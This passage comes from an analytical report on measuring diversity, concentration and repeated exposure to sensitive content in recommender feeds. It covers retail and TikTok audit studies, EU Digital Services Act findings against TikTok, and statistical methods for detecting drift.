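The first part on the right is the user's own entropy. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the user's mix of topics is from the average mix. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. Averaging over all users gives the identity:

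pooled entropy = average individual entropy + average divergence from the pooled mix

The last term, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how much users differ from one another. An operator who knows any two of the three quantities can calculate the third, but can infer little about the others from one alone.

For example, two users at first split their time equally between cooking and football. Later, one spends 90 percent of their time on cooking and 10 percent on football, and the other does the reverse. The effective numbers in the table are e raised to the power of each entropy or divergence.

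| | Entropy before | Entropy after | Effective number before | Effective number after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled consumption | 0.693 | 0.693 | 2 | 2 |
| Average individual | 0.693 | 0.325 | 2 | 1.38 |
| Between users | 0 | 0.368 | 1 | 1.44 |

Cooking and football each still account for half of all viewing, so the pooled entropy, the Gini coefficient and the HHI across topics are unchanged. But each user's viewing has narrowed from two effective topics to about 1.4, and all the variety that individuals lost has become difference between them. Effective numbers multiply instead of adding, so the within-user figure of 1.38 times the between-user figure of 1.44 gives the pooled total of about 2. The between-user figure can be read as the number of completely separate audiences that would produce the same divergence. It would reach 2 if one user watched only cooking and the other only football.

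The opposite change is just as hard to detect with one measure. In the earlier example, four users each start with a different item and end with an equal mix of the same two items. Their average individual entropy rises from 0 to 0.693, while pooled entropy falls from 1.386 to 0.693 and the between-user part falls from 1.386 to 0.

Real users are not equally active. The identity still holds if the operator weights each user by their share of total consumption, but the heaviest users then dominate both averages. The operator can instead count every user equally and calculate m from the users' shares rather than total plays. The result describes the typical user, but m no longer matches the topic's share of all viewing.

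Small samples cause a more serious problem. They make the entropy estimate too low for each user but hardly affect the estimate for the pool, which contains everyone's plays, so the shortfall appears as a difference between users. If all users have the same taste, spread equally over ten topics, and each plays 20 items a month, the identity will give a between-user part of about 0.225 when the true value is zero. One way to correct for this is to shuffle the plays randomly among users, keeping each user's number of plays the same, and recalculate the between-user part. Only the excess over this shuffled figure is evidence that users differ.

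### A retail experiment with the opposite result to the podcast one

In the Spotify podcast experiment, personalisation narrowed each listener's range of categories and made listeners less alike. A large retail experiment found nearly the reverse, and separating the three levels helps explain why.

Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, analysed a test on the Canadian website of one of North America's five largest retailers. The test ran for two weeks in August 2013 and covered 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products. The retailer assigned about 10 percent of visitors to a panel of products that "people who viewed this item also viewed", and another 10 percent to a panel based on what people had purchased together. A control group saw no recommendations. Both panels used collaborative filtering and appeared on product pages, usually displaying six products.

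Total sales became more concentrated with both panels. The purchase-based panel raised the Gini coefficient in 15 of the shop's 16 main product categories, and the rise was statistically significant in seven. In home and pet products, for example, the coefficient rose from 0.68 to 0.80. The best-selling subcategory accounted for 5.6 percent of purchases, compared with 2.2 percent in the control group, and the top five together accounted for 14.5 percent, compared with 10.0 percent.

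The results for individuals were inconsistent, partly because the measure could hardly detect a change. Lee and Hosanagar calculated each person's Gini coefficient over everything the shop sold, including what the person had not bought, and all the averages were close to 0.998. With 963 subcategories, someone who buys from one has a coefficient of 0.9990, and someone who buys equally from two has 0.9979, so doubling the number of subcategories lowers the coefficient by only about 0.001. Most buyers also bought just one item during the test, so their purchases could not be varied.

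The result was clearer for films. With recommendations, individual customers bought from a wider range of genres, but total film sales became more concentrated. The leading genre's share was 11 percentage points higher with the purchase-based panel than in the control group. Both effects can occur together when a recommender leads many people to the same products, even if those products are new to each of them. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (2009), an earlier theoretical study that Hosanagar co-wrote, had predicted this combination.

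Lee and Hosanagar looked for this pattern in what people bought together. In the control group, customers who bought from the best-selling subcategory had also bought from 43 others, compared with 61 in the group with the purchase-based panel. They conclude that customers explored more but in similar directions. Part of the increase may be arithmetic, since a subcategory with more buyers will usually be linked to more of the others. But the entropy identity supports a similar conclusion, because differences between customers must shrink if individual diversity holds steady or rises while the diversity of total sales falls. The identity is exact only for entropy, and the study used the Gini coefficient, so this is an inference rather than a measurement.

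Buyers who saw the purchase-based panel bought about 5 percent more items each. Sales rose even in the least popular subcategories, but they rose more in popular ones, so concentration increased and the less popular subcategories lost market share.

The experiment also shows that coverage can be misleading when groups differ in size. The control group made six times as many purchases as the group that saw the purchase-based panel. Control customers bought 10,910 different products, or 13.3 percent of the total, compared with 2,825, or 3.4 percent, in the other group. Dividing by purchases reverses the result, with 0.35 different products per purchase in the control group and 0.55 in the other. Neither comparison is fair, because the number of different products grows more slowly than the number of purchases. For the Gini coefficient, Lee and Hosanagar avoided the problem by repeatedly drawing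 random samples of the control group to match the size of the other groups.

The two experiments compare as follows.

| | Retail, purchase-based panel | Podcasts, personalised shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Control group saw | No recommendations | Podcasts popular among similar people |
| Individual diversity | No consistent change, but higher for films | Lower |
| Catalogue concentration | Higher | Lower |
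| Between-user difference | Probably lower | Higher |

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* attributes the contrast to differences in the measures, the algorithms and the settings. The measures cannot fully explain it, because the podcast study also calculated a Gini coefficient across items. Among the 1,000 most popular podcasts, the coefficient fell from 0.692 to 0.642 with personalisation, whereas recommendations raised the retailer's.

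Differences between the algorithms could explain this result. Collaborative filtering needs records of past views or purchases, so it rarely recommends a product that few people have bought. Spotify's neural network used each person's music listening, so it could give two people of the same age and country quite different lists. The settings also differed. Recommendations based on purchases tend to suggest products that go together, such as a stove for someone looking at a tent, which can add a category to a person's shopping. A listener who finds a suitable podcast has less reason to try another kind.

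The control groups probably matter at least as much. Spotify compared personalisation with a list of popular podcasts, which already concentrated listening on a few programmes. The retailer compared recommendations with none, so its control group found products by searching and browsing. In the Netflix estimates, the current recommender lowers the HHI by 30 percent compared with popularity ranking, but raises it by about 3 percent compared with random recommendations. An operator who tests a new recommender only against a list of popular items will therefore probably find that it spreads consumption more widely, even if consumption would have been spread wider still without recommendations.

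## Measuring repeated exposure to sensitive content

Diversity scores treat all topics as interchangeable. If one of ten equally common topics grows to 70 percent of a user's viewing, the effective number of topics falls by the same amount whether that topic is chess or self-harm. The score can rise as the content gets worse, since a user who switches from only chess videos to an equal mix of chess and self-harm videos goes from one effective topic to two. To find out how much people see of a sensitive topic, such as self-harm, extreme dieting or gambling, an operator has to choose the topic in advance and measure it directly.

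### One short feed measured in several ways

The simplest measure of exposure to a sensitive topic is its platform-wide prevalence, the topic's share of everything the service showed to all users. Like total engagement, it can hide heavy exposure in a small group. Suppose a service shows one user 20 videos in a day, six of them on a sensitive topic (marked S).

| Time of day | Videos in the order shown |
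|---|---|
| Afternoon | – – – – S – – – – – – – |
| After midnight | S S S – S S – – |

Four figures describe this feed:

- The topic share is the topic's share of what one user saw, here 6 of 20, or 30 percent.
- The longest run is the largest number of videos on the topic in a row, here three.
- The follow-on rate is the chance that, after one video on the topic, the next is on it too. This happens after three of the six, so the rate is 50 percent. If the same 20 videos came in random order, it would be about 26 percent.
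- The night share is the part of the exposure that falls at night. Five of the six sensitive videos came after midnight, compared with eight of all 20.

If the operator knows every user's topic share, it can also count the users above a threshold, such as 20 percent. Suppose the service has 1,000 users who each see 20 videos. The table compares three ways it could show them 60 sensitive videos in total.

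| | Ten users have the feed above | Ten users see six each, spread out | Sixty users see one each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform-wide prevalence | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Users with a topic share of 20% or more | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Topic share of an exposed user | 30% | 30% | 5% |
| Longest run | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Follow-on rate | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Prevalence is the same in all three cases. The threshold count reveals the small exposed group, but only the longest run and the follow-on rate show whether the service spread the videos out.

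Users who see few videos can cross an exposure threshold by chance. If a topic makes up 5 percent of what a recommender tends to show someone, there is a 1.6 percent chance that at least four of their next 20 videos will be on it. On a service with a million such users who each see 20 videos a day, about 16,000 would reach 20 percent by chance on any given day, but almost none would if the share were measured over 200 videos.

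A percentage can also make heavy exposure look small. *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (Amnesty International, 2025) recounts an investigation into the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old British girl. The investigation found that roughly 13 percent of the 16,000 Instagram posts she viewed in her last six months related to suicide, depression or self-harm. That is about 2,100 posts, or 11 a day, so a monitor should report the count as well as the percentage.

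Some platforms already measure use by time of day. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compares what TikTok and Meta tell European regulators with internal documents from American lawsuits against them. One TikTok study found that 19 percent of users aged 13 to 15, and 25 percent of those aged 16 and 17, were active between midnight and 5 a.m. TikTok also classed more than 3.5 hours of use a day, with two hours at night, as "unbalanced engagement", and more than six hours a day as "objective harmful usage".

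An expert for the plaintiffs put 10 million users in the six-hour group, and Chapman and Steinberg presume that these were American minors. But TikTok placed six hours at the 99th percentile, so 10 million would be 1 percent of about a billion users, close to TikTok's worldwide total. Most of the figures are also undated, and the documents released so far mainly support the plaintiffs. The figures cover when and how long people used the app, and would have to be combined with topic labels to show what people saw at night.

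### Labels and rare topics

The operator first needs a rule for what content belongs to a topic. Meta's *Eating Disorder Awareness Posts Bundle* shows why this is difficult. In one of its two posts, a user described their own eating disorder to raise awareness. In the other, a self-described mental health professional gave advice on how to talk about thin people's weight. At first review, Meta removed the whole first post and one photo from the second. A monitor that labels content only by subject avoids such judgements, but it counts advice on recovery and encouragement to starve as the same thing.

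People or software then have to apply the rule. Precision and recall measure how well a classifier does this. Precision is the share of flagged videos that are on the topic, and recall is the share of videos on the topic that the classifier flags. A classifier can score well on both in a test and still give a badly wrong estimate of a rare topic's prevalence.

Suppose 100 of 100,000 videos are about self-harm. A classifier finds 90 of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, which is 999 videos. It flags 1,089 in total, so the measured prevalence is 1.1 percent when the true figure is 0.1 percent, and only one flag in twelve is correct. The operator can correct for this if the error rates are known:

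true prevalence = (flagged share − false-alarm rate)/(recall − false-alarm rate)

In this example, the formula gives (0.01089 − 0.01)/(0.9 − 0.01), or 0.1 percent. But if the operator took the false-alarm rate to be 0.9 percent instead of 1 percent, the estimate would be 0.21 percent, more than twice as high. For rare topics, people therefore have to check a large sample of ordinary videos to measure the false-alarm rate precisely.

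*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo to label TikTok videos from their descriptions, hashtags and uploaders' profiles. For sports betting, the model reached 99 percent precision and 92 percent recall against the majority view of four human raters. But half of the 300 test videos came from searches for the topic. At those scores, the model would have wrongly flagged only about one of the 150 or so videos on other subjects. If 1 percent of the videos in an ordinary feed were about betting, more than four in ten flags would be wrong at the same false-alarm rate.

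Threshold counts are less sensitive to random false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, a user who sees 200 videos will have about two false flags, far too few to reach a 20 percent threshold. Missed videos are a bigger problem for runs. A classifier that misses one video in five at random will detect all six videos in a run of six only 26 percent of the time.

In practice, classifier errors are often systematic. Amnesty International found that users avoid automated moderation by replacing letters with numbers or words with emojis, and that one emoji used to mean suicide seems to have worked for years. A classifier that can't recognize these substitutions will repeatedly miss such videos for the users who see the most of them.

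### Meta's study of teenagers

An internal Meta study shows how much an average can conceal. Reuters reported on it in October 2025 in *Instagram shows more 'eating disorder adjacent' content to vulnerable teens*, and the Deccan Chronicle published a longer version, which includes the figures, under the same title. During the 2023–2024 school year, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers whether and how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Researchers then manually reviewed a sample of what each teenager had seen over three months, looking for posts that prominently displayed certain body parts, judged body types or related to disordered eating.

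Such posts made up 10.5 percent of what was seen by the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies, compared with 3.3 percent for the others. The average over all 1,149 teenagers is about 4.7 percent, which describes neither group. The 10.5 percent is also an average, so a smaller group among the 223 may have seen far more.

The study measured exposure, and the researchers stressed that they could not establish what caused the difference. The posts may have made the teenagers feel worse, or teenagers who already felt bad may have looked for them. The recommender could also have shown more such posts to people who lingered on them.

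Meta's screening tools missed 98.5 percent of the sensitive content that the company thought might be inappropriate for teenagers. It had built them to catch posts that break Instagram's rules, and most of this content was allowed. A monitor that reused the moderation labels would therefore have found almost none of the exposure.

Surveys can avoid the labelling problem, but they usually measure whether people have seen sensitive content at all, rather than how often. In a 2021 survey, about 8 percent of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 said they had seen someone harm themselves or threaten to do so, according to testimony reported by Shepparton News. This figure doesn't show how many of them saw such content repeatedly.

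### Tests with automated accounts

Outside researchers usually can't see what a platform shows its users, so they create test accounts, operate them according to fixed rules and record the recommendations. In 2023, Amnesty International concluded from such tests that TikTok's "For You" feed could easily draw children who showed an interest in mental health into a stream of harmful videos. In 2025, it ran another test with three accounts in France, each with a stated age of 13. A researcher watched each video about sadness or mental health twice and skipped the rest.

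Within 15 to 20 minutes, nearly all the videos in the three feeds were related to mental health, and up to half were sad or depressive. Two of the accounts received videos expressing suicidal thoughts within 45 minutes, and all three did within three hours.

Amnesty International and its technical partners copied parts of one account's viewing history onto new accounts and collected what TikTok recommended next, without watching or skipping any of the new videos. When sad videos that the original account had watched made up 4.9 percent of the copied history, almost 13 percent of the recommended videos were sad. When they made up 7.6 percent, 16 percent of the recommended videos were sad. The copied history had a weaker effect on recommendations of self-harm videos.

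Amnesty International interprets these results as a multiplication of sad content. But the 4.9 percent appears to be a share of all videos in the history, including those the account had skipped. The sad videos had been on screen for much longer than the skipped ones, so their share of viewing time was larger than their share of videos. The test shows that the feed responds to viewing time, but not that TikTok favours sad videos over other subjects the account might have watched as closely. It also used only 12 automated accounts. The shares are conservative because human reviewers counted a video as sad only if they agreed.

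Kaplan and colleagues, two of whom had helped with Amnesty International's automated tests, found that recommendations responded similarly to less distressing subjects. Their accounts searched for cooking, fitness or sports betting, watched 25 of the results, and then watched every video on that topic in the next 200 recommendations. The topic's share of recommendations reached 44.5 percent for cooking and betting and 38 percent for fitness. For accounts that skipped every video, the shares were 8.5 percent for cooking and 1.5 percent each for fitness and betting.

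They then copied the cooking account's history onto new accounts that behaved differently for another 200 videos.

| Behaviour towards cooking videos | Cooking share of the feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then pressed "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from that of an account with no history. In 15 further runs across the three topics, the button reduced exposure more than skipping did in ten and about as much in the other five.

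In 11 of the 15 runs, TikTok showed significantly more of a topic to accounts that had started watching it again after skipping it than to accounts that kept skipping it. Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse. It happened less often after accounts had used the button, and less often for betting than for cooking. Because the accounts had started watching the videos again, the result doesn't show that the topic would have returned by itself.

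*Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi, 2026) measured how often 30 new accounts were shown mental health videos over the first seven days of January 2026. On the first day, half the accounts searched for phrases expressing distress, such as feeling lonely and empty, and half searched for help with depression. Each then went through 40 recommended videos a day. Mental health videos made up about 45 percent of these, or 18 a day, for accounts that watched them for longer, whichever phrases those accounts had searched for. The share was 11 to 13 percent for accounts that skipped them and 16 to 20 percent for accounts that watched everything briefly.

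Among the accounts that kept watching, those that had searched for help received more supportive than potentially harmful videos, while those that had expressed distress received more potentially harmful than supportive ones. Both groups received some potentially harmful videos about suicide and self-harm. The split between supportive and harmful videos is less certain than the total for mental health videos. The researchers checked their language model against one person's labels for 100 videos, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The model scored 77 percent at recognising mental health videos, but only about 65 percent at recognising harmful ones and 64 percent at recognising supportive ones.

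Jamie and colleagues also conclude that a single search has a lasting effect, because accounts that avoided mental health videos continued to receive some. But every account had made such a search, so there were no accounts without one to compare against. The remaining 11 to 13 percent could partly be what TikTok shows any new user, or the classifier's false positives.

Results of this kind may not last. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) repeated earlier tests in early 2025, the oldest from more than three and a half years before. TikTok had changed so much that the work took about nine person-months. The original study had found that following an account influenced recommendations most, but the new one found that watching videos did. Using a different evaluation metric or giving the test accounts slightly different interests could also change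 the conclusion. Regulators who want to know whether a platform has improved therefore need tests that run continuously with the same method.

### Donated viewing histories

Researchers can use automated accounts to test how a recommender responds to a given behaviour, but they need real viewing histories to learn how many people behave that way. European data-protection law lets users request their own records from a platform, and some users share these records with researchers.

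Few people usually donate their data when asked. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) reports that 430 of the 1,590 survey participants invited to donate their TikTok data signed up, and 203 of them then dropped out, leaving at most 227, or 14 percent. A pattern that affects 1 percent of users would appear in two or three of those who remained, and people who agree to share their histories may differ from those who don't.

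TikTok's file covers 180 days and lists only each video's address and the time the user started watching. These times are enough to calculate night-time use. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) also used them to estimate how much of each video people watched, and used a model to analyse the videos. Videos can only be analysed if they are still online. Some had disappeared by the time Amnesty International replayed its histories, possibly because TikTok had removed them. If the most harmful videos are the most likely to disappear, donated histories will understate exposure to them.

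### What the Digital Services Act requires

Platforms hold complete records and could calculate all these measures for every user. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest of them, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, to examine the risks their services create. TikTok has been in this group since 25 April 2023, according to the University of Luxembourg's *TikTok under the DSA* (2026). Three articles matter most here:

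- Article 34 requires a platform to assess systemic risks at least once a year, including risks to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being. It has to consider how the design of its recommender influences those risks.
- Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has identified. Changing the recommender is one of the options listed.
- Article 40 requires a platform to give regulators the data they need to check compliance, and to give approved researchers data for studying systemic risks. Researchers who meet certain conditions can also get access to public data.

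None of these articles prescribes a measure of repeated exposure or a limit on it, so a platform can choose to measure topic shares, runs or something much less informative. Isola, in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* (2026), found that Facebook's and Instagram's risk reports mention mental well-being as a concern in every risk area but contain no separate analysis of how features designed to increase engagement affect it.

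Dittmer, who works for Amnesty International, argues in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (2026) that the law leaves regulators to prove a breach but doesn't first set clear standards. She wants binding design rules that companies must prove they follow. A platform could get around a single numerical limit by keeping every feed just below it. Requiring all platforms to publish the same set of measures would avoid this and allow comparison between platforms.

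In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta were not giving researchers adequate access to data, as EUobserver reported in *TikTok and Meta breaching the DSA, EU Commission finds*. Limited access is one reason much of the outside evidence comes from automated accounts.

### TikTok's report on "Concentrated Content"

In its 2025 risk report, TikTok discusses repeated exposure as "Concentrated Content". Isola examines this in detail in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026). TikTok accepts in the report that personalised recommendations can narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing can harm well-being even if every video follows its rules.

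TikTok's main safeguard is a set of "dispersion models" meant to stop the feed from showing a series of similar videos on certain themes. Chapman and Steinberg say these themes include borderline extreme dieting and fitness, sexual content and mental health narratives. TikTok doesn't state how many similar videos in a row it allows, only that it adjusts its tolerance in response to new information.

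TikTok rates the risk as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. The rating also covers excessive use and social comparison, so it doesn't show the effect of dispersion on repeated exposure separately. To support the lower rating, TikTok cites the removal of 20,766 videos about suicide and self-harm and 57,325 about dangerous activities and challenges, all following user reports between the third quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025.

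Isola points out that the removed videos are different from the ones dispersion is meant to spread out. Suppose TikTok shows a teenager 40 videos about loneliness in a row and removes none, because all of them are permitted. If a dispersion model then cuts the longest run from 40 to two, the number of removals is still zero. The removal count therefore can't show whether the safeguard works, and it may rise just because people upload or report more forbidden videos.

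TikTok also states that 2,619,937 users in the EU had filtered out keywords or hashtags by March 2025. Chapman and Steinberg object that this figure doesn't show whether the filters work. It would be the same if unwanted videos had kept reaching those users under other hashtags.

TikTok could test dispersion directly by calculating the follow-on rate and the number of long runs for both the feeds it showed and the feeds its recommender would have produced without the dispersion models. Nobody would need to see the undispersed feeds. In its manual tests, Amnesty International saw no sign that TikTok was breaking up the stream of sad videos, but it had no such comparison, so it could not tell whether the stream would have been worse without dispersion.

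### The Commission's case against TikTok

The Commission opened its investigation on 19 February 2024. According to IT-Online, it also covered advertising transparency, but that part ended in December 2025 when TikTok made binding commitments. The Commission has since issued three sets of preliminary findings about the app's design.

On 6 February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed the harm that infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations could do. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) states that TikTok had disregarded important indicators of compulsive use, including how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. American court documents show that TikTok had studied night-time use by at least some minors. A TikTok spokesperson told Gizmodo that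 the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless" (*EU Says TikTok's Addictive Design Likely Violates the Law*).

Findings on minors' accounts followed on 24 July. They concerned public profiles and the recommendation of older minors' videos to any user, according to a notice from Malta's data-protection authority (IDPC, *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act*, 2026).

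The European Commission's preliminary findings of 6 November 2026 concern repeated exposure. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, which can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission found failures in both risk assessment and mitigation. SCL, a British society for technology law, reports two objections to TikTok's safeguards: attempts to diversify the feed do not sufficiently reduce how often people see similar videos, and the "Not Interested" button may not be enough because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time.

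The audits support the Commission's description of how the feed responds to viewing, but the evidence on the button is mixed. In the cooking test by Kaplan and colleagues, accounts watched each cooking video before pressing the button, and their exposure still fell to the level of a new account. However, these accounts pressed it for every cooking video they saw. Many users may not know the button exists, because TikTok puts it in the share menu or behind a long press. The effect also sometimes disappeared once an account started watching the topic again.

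The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' stated preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to use, and test the algorithm regularly. The notice announcing the findings does not specify how much repetition would be acceptable.

TikTok rejected these findings too, calling them "fundamentally inaccurate" and saying it gave users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see, in a statement to Reuters quoted in Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*. In mid-November, TikTok still had to reply formally to the Commission, which must also consult a board of national regulators. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine TikTok up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

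## Detecting a change and deciding when to raise an alert

Measures of diversity, concentration and exposure fluctuate from day to day even when nothing important has changed, so an operator has to decide how large a change must be, and how long it must last, before someone investigates. Reviewers stop reading the alerts if the rule is too sensitive, but viewing can narrow unnoticed for months if it is too lax.

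### Comparing two distributions

Suppose that four topics accounted for 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of viewing in a reference month, and that some months later the shares are 50, 28, 15 and 7 percent. A common measure of such a difference is the population stability index, or PSI. Banks use it to check whether loan applicants still resemble the customers whose records went into a credit model. For each topic, it multiplies the change in share by the logarithm of the ratio between the new share and the old one, and then adds up the results:

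PSI = Σ (new − old) × ln(new/old) = 0.022 + 0.001 + 0.014 + 0.011 = 0.049 (after rounding)

du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, give the usual rule of thumb. A PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 means a small one, and anything higher means a substantial one. By this rule, the example would not raise an alert. But the effective number of topics has fallen from 3.60 to 3.23, so viewing is about 10 percent less varied.

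The PSI also cannot distinguish narrowing from other changes, as the table shows. Every row starts from shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, which give an effective number of 3.60.

| New shares | PSI | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Effective topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 28 / 15 / 7 | 0.049 | 0.006 | 3.23 |
| 30 / 40 / 20 / 10 | 0.058 | 0.007 | 3.60 |
| 10 / 20 / 30 / 40 | 0.913 | 0.106 | 3.60 |

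When the two leading topics swap places, the PSI is higher than in the first row, although viewing is exactly as varied as before. A monitor therefore needs a diversity score to detect narrowing and a distance such as the PSI to detect other changes in the mix.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which also measures differences between users, can compare two periods by measuring how far each period's mix of topics is from the average of the two. For small changes it is about an eighth of the PSI, so it needs its own threshold. Its advantage is that it never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69), whereas the PSI becomes infinite if a topic has no plays in one of the periods, as happens whenever a new topic appears.

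The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test adds up the shares category by category and takes the largest gap between the two running totals. Topics have no natural order, so the result depends on how they are arranged. In the example, the gap is 10 percentage points if the topics run from largest to smallest, but 5 if the third topic comes first and the largest second. The test suits ordered quantities, such as the share of each user's viewing that goes to a sensitive topic. If one user in twenty goes from 5 to 50 percent and nobody else changes, the gap is 0.05. It would be the same if those users had gone to only 6 percent, because the gap depends on how many users passed a given point, not how far beyond it they went.

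For embeddings, such as the song vectors behind the GS-score, an operator can use the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It requires no topic labels, only a function that gives the similarity of any two items:

MMD² = average similarity within the old period + average similarity within the new period − 2 × average similarity between the periods

Whether the MMD detects a change depends on the similarity function. Suppose everyone first plays songs at position 0 on a line, and later half of all plays are at −1 and half at 1. If similarity is the product of two positions, the MMD is zero because it compares only the average positions, which are both 0. If similarity falls with distance d as e^(−d²/2), MMD² is 1 + 0.57 − 2 × 0.61, or about 0.35, so the change is visible. Both periods must use the same version of the embeddings.

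All these distances are positive in a finite sample even if nothing has changed. When the reference shares are known exactly, chance alone gives a PSI of about (k − 1)/n for k topics and n plays. With 21 topics, this is 0.1 for 200 plays, which reaches the alert level, and close to zero for a million plays. du Pisanie and colleagues describe a way to set a threshold that accounts for this chance variation. The operator draws many random samples of the same size from the reference shares, calculates the distance for each, and sets the threshold at the value that only 5 percent of them exceed.

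### Adding up small changes over time

Comparing two periods works best for a change that is large by the time of the comparison. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, can detect a smaller one by adding up evidence from day to day. The British statistician E. S. Page introduced it for quality control in 1954. To detect a fall in diversity, let z be the number of standard deviations by which today's value is below the reference average. The chart updates a running sum S:

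new S = max(0, old S + z − k)

The slack, k, stops ordinary fluctuations from building up, and the maximum resets the sum to zero after a run of normal days. The system raises an alert when S exceeds a threshold, h. The statistics software SigmaXL uses defaults of k = 0.5 and h = 5, which suit detecting a shift of about one standard deviation.

Suppose the effective number of topics averages 3.60 in the reference period and has a daily standard deviation of 0.10.

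| Day | Effective topics | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.62 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.57 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.48 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 3.52 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.45 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 3.50 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 3.43 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 3.49 | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| 9 | 3.46 | 1.4 | 5.2 (alert) |

No day is even two standard deviations below average, so a rule that checked each day separately would probably have missed the fall. The chart would have raised an alert on the second day of a sudden drop to 3.23.

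Engineers choose h using the average run length, the average time until an alert. If daily values are independent and normally distributed, the settings above give a false alarm about once every 930 days and detect a fall of one standard deviation in about ten days. Lowering h to 4 shortens detection to about eight days but produces a false alarm roughly every 340 days. Either setting is acceptable for an operator with one chart, but with 1,000 charts the first would produce about one false alarm a day and the second about three.

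A CUSUM needs a reference average, which the operator has to choose. ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, instead keeps a window of recent values between 0 and 1. After each new value it tries different ways of cutting the window into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a threshold, it discards the older part. With n₀ and n₁ values in the parts, n in total and a false-alarm setting δ, the threshold in the basic version is

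ε = √(ln(4n/δ)/(2m)), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

For δ = 0.05 and 1,000 plays in each part, a topic's share has to change by 11 percentage points to be detected, so the rise from 40 to 50 percent would probably be missed. With 100,000 plays in each part, a change of 1.3 points is enough. After a cut, later data is compared with the new level. The operator should therefore record the averages before and after each cut, or there will be no record of a series of small changes.

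### Tests that stay valid under daily checking

A conventional test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate is designed for a single use. If it runs every day on new data, it will raise about 18 false alarms a year even when nothing changes. Repeatedly testing accumulated data also produces too many false alarms. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated a test with a 10 percent false-alarm rate. The rate held when they checked the result once, but quickly rose above 10 percent when they checked after every new observation. Dividing the permitted error among all the checks keeps the overall false-alarm rate within its limit, but makes the test much less sensitive because it ignores the overlap between successive checks.

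A more efficient approach treats the test as a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that consumption has changed, at odds that are fair if it hasn't. If consumption hasn't changed, the gambler has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 units, however long the betting continues. The monitor can therefore check as often as the operator likes and raise an alert when the gambler reaches 20 units.

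Suppose the leading topic's usual share is 40 percent, and the gambler suspects it has risen to 50 percent. Each independently sampled play multiplies the gambler's money by 1.25 if it is on that topic and by 0.833 if it isn't. At a share of 40 percent, the average multiplier is 0.4 × 1.25 + 0.6 × 0.833 = 1, so the bet is fair. At 50 percent, the money grows by about 2 percent per play and typically reaches 20 units after about 147 plays.

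But the same gambler takes a long time to detect a change that comes late. While the share is still 40 percent, the money typically shrinks by about 2 percent per play. After 4,000 normal plays, the gambler needs about 4,100 plays from the changed distribution to recover and reach 20 units. In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) keep part of the money in reserve for bets that start at every later point, so the bet that starts just after the change has no earlier losses to recover. In their experiments, this method detected changes two to five times faster than earlier methods when the change came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal observations. They also prove that if the chance of ever raising a false alarm must stay below a fixed limit, detection has to take longer the later a change might come, though the delay need only grow with the logarithm of that time.

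This guarantee is stricter than the average run length of a CUSUM, which will eventually raise a false alarm. A team that can investigate one false alarm every two years may prefer the CUSUM because it is simpler.

The bet determines which changes a test can detect. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, point out that a bet on scores moving up or down fails if the scores spread out equally in both directions. If half of users narrow their viewing and the other half broaden it, the average diversity score may not change. Kuang and Xia therefore run a second bet on whether scores move towards the extremes or the middle, and split the gambler's money between the two. Their combined test detected symmetric changes that an earlier method almost never found.

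### Any change or a harmful one

Even a reliable test for change will detect changes that nobody minds. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) cites an argument that a good machine-learning system should affect the world, so a shift in its data can be a sign that it works. For example, a recommender that helps people discover jazz will change the mix of music they listen to.

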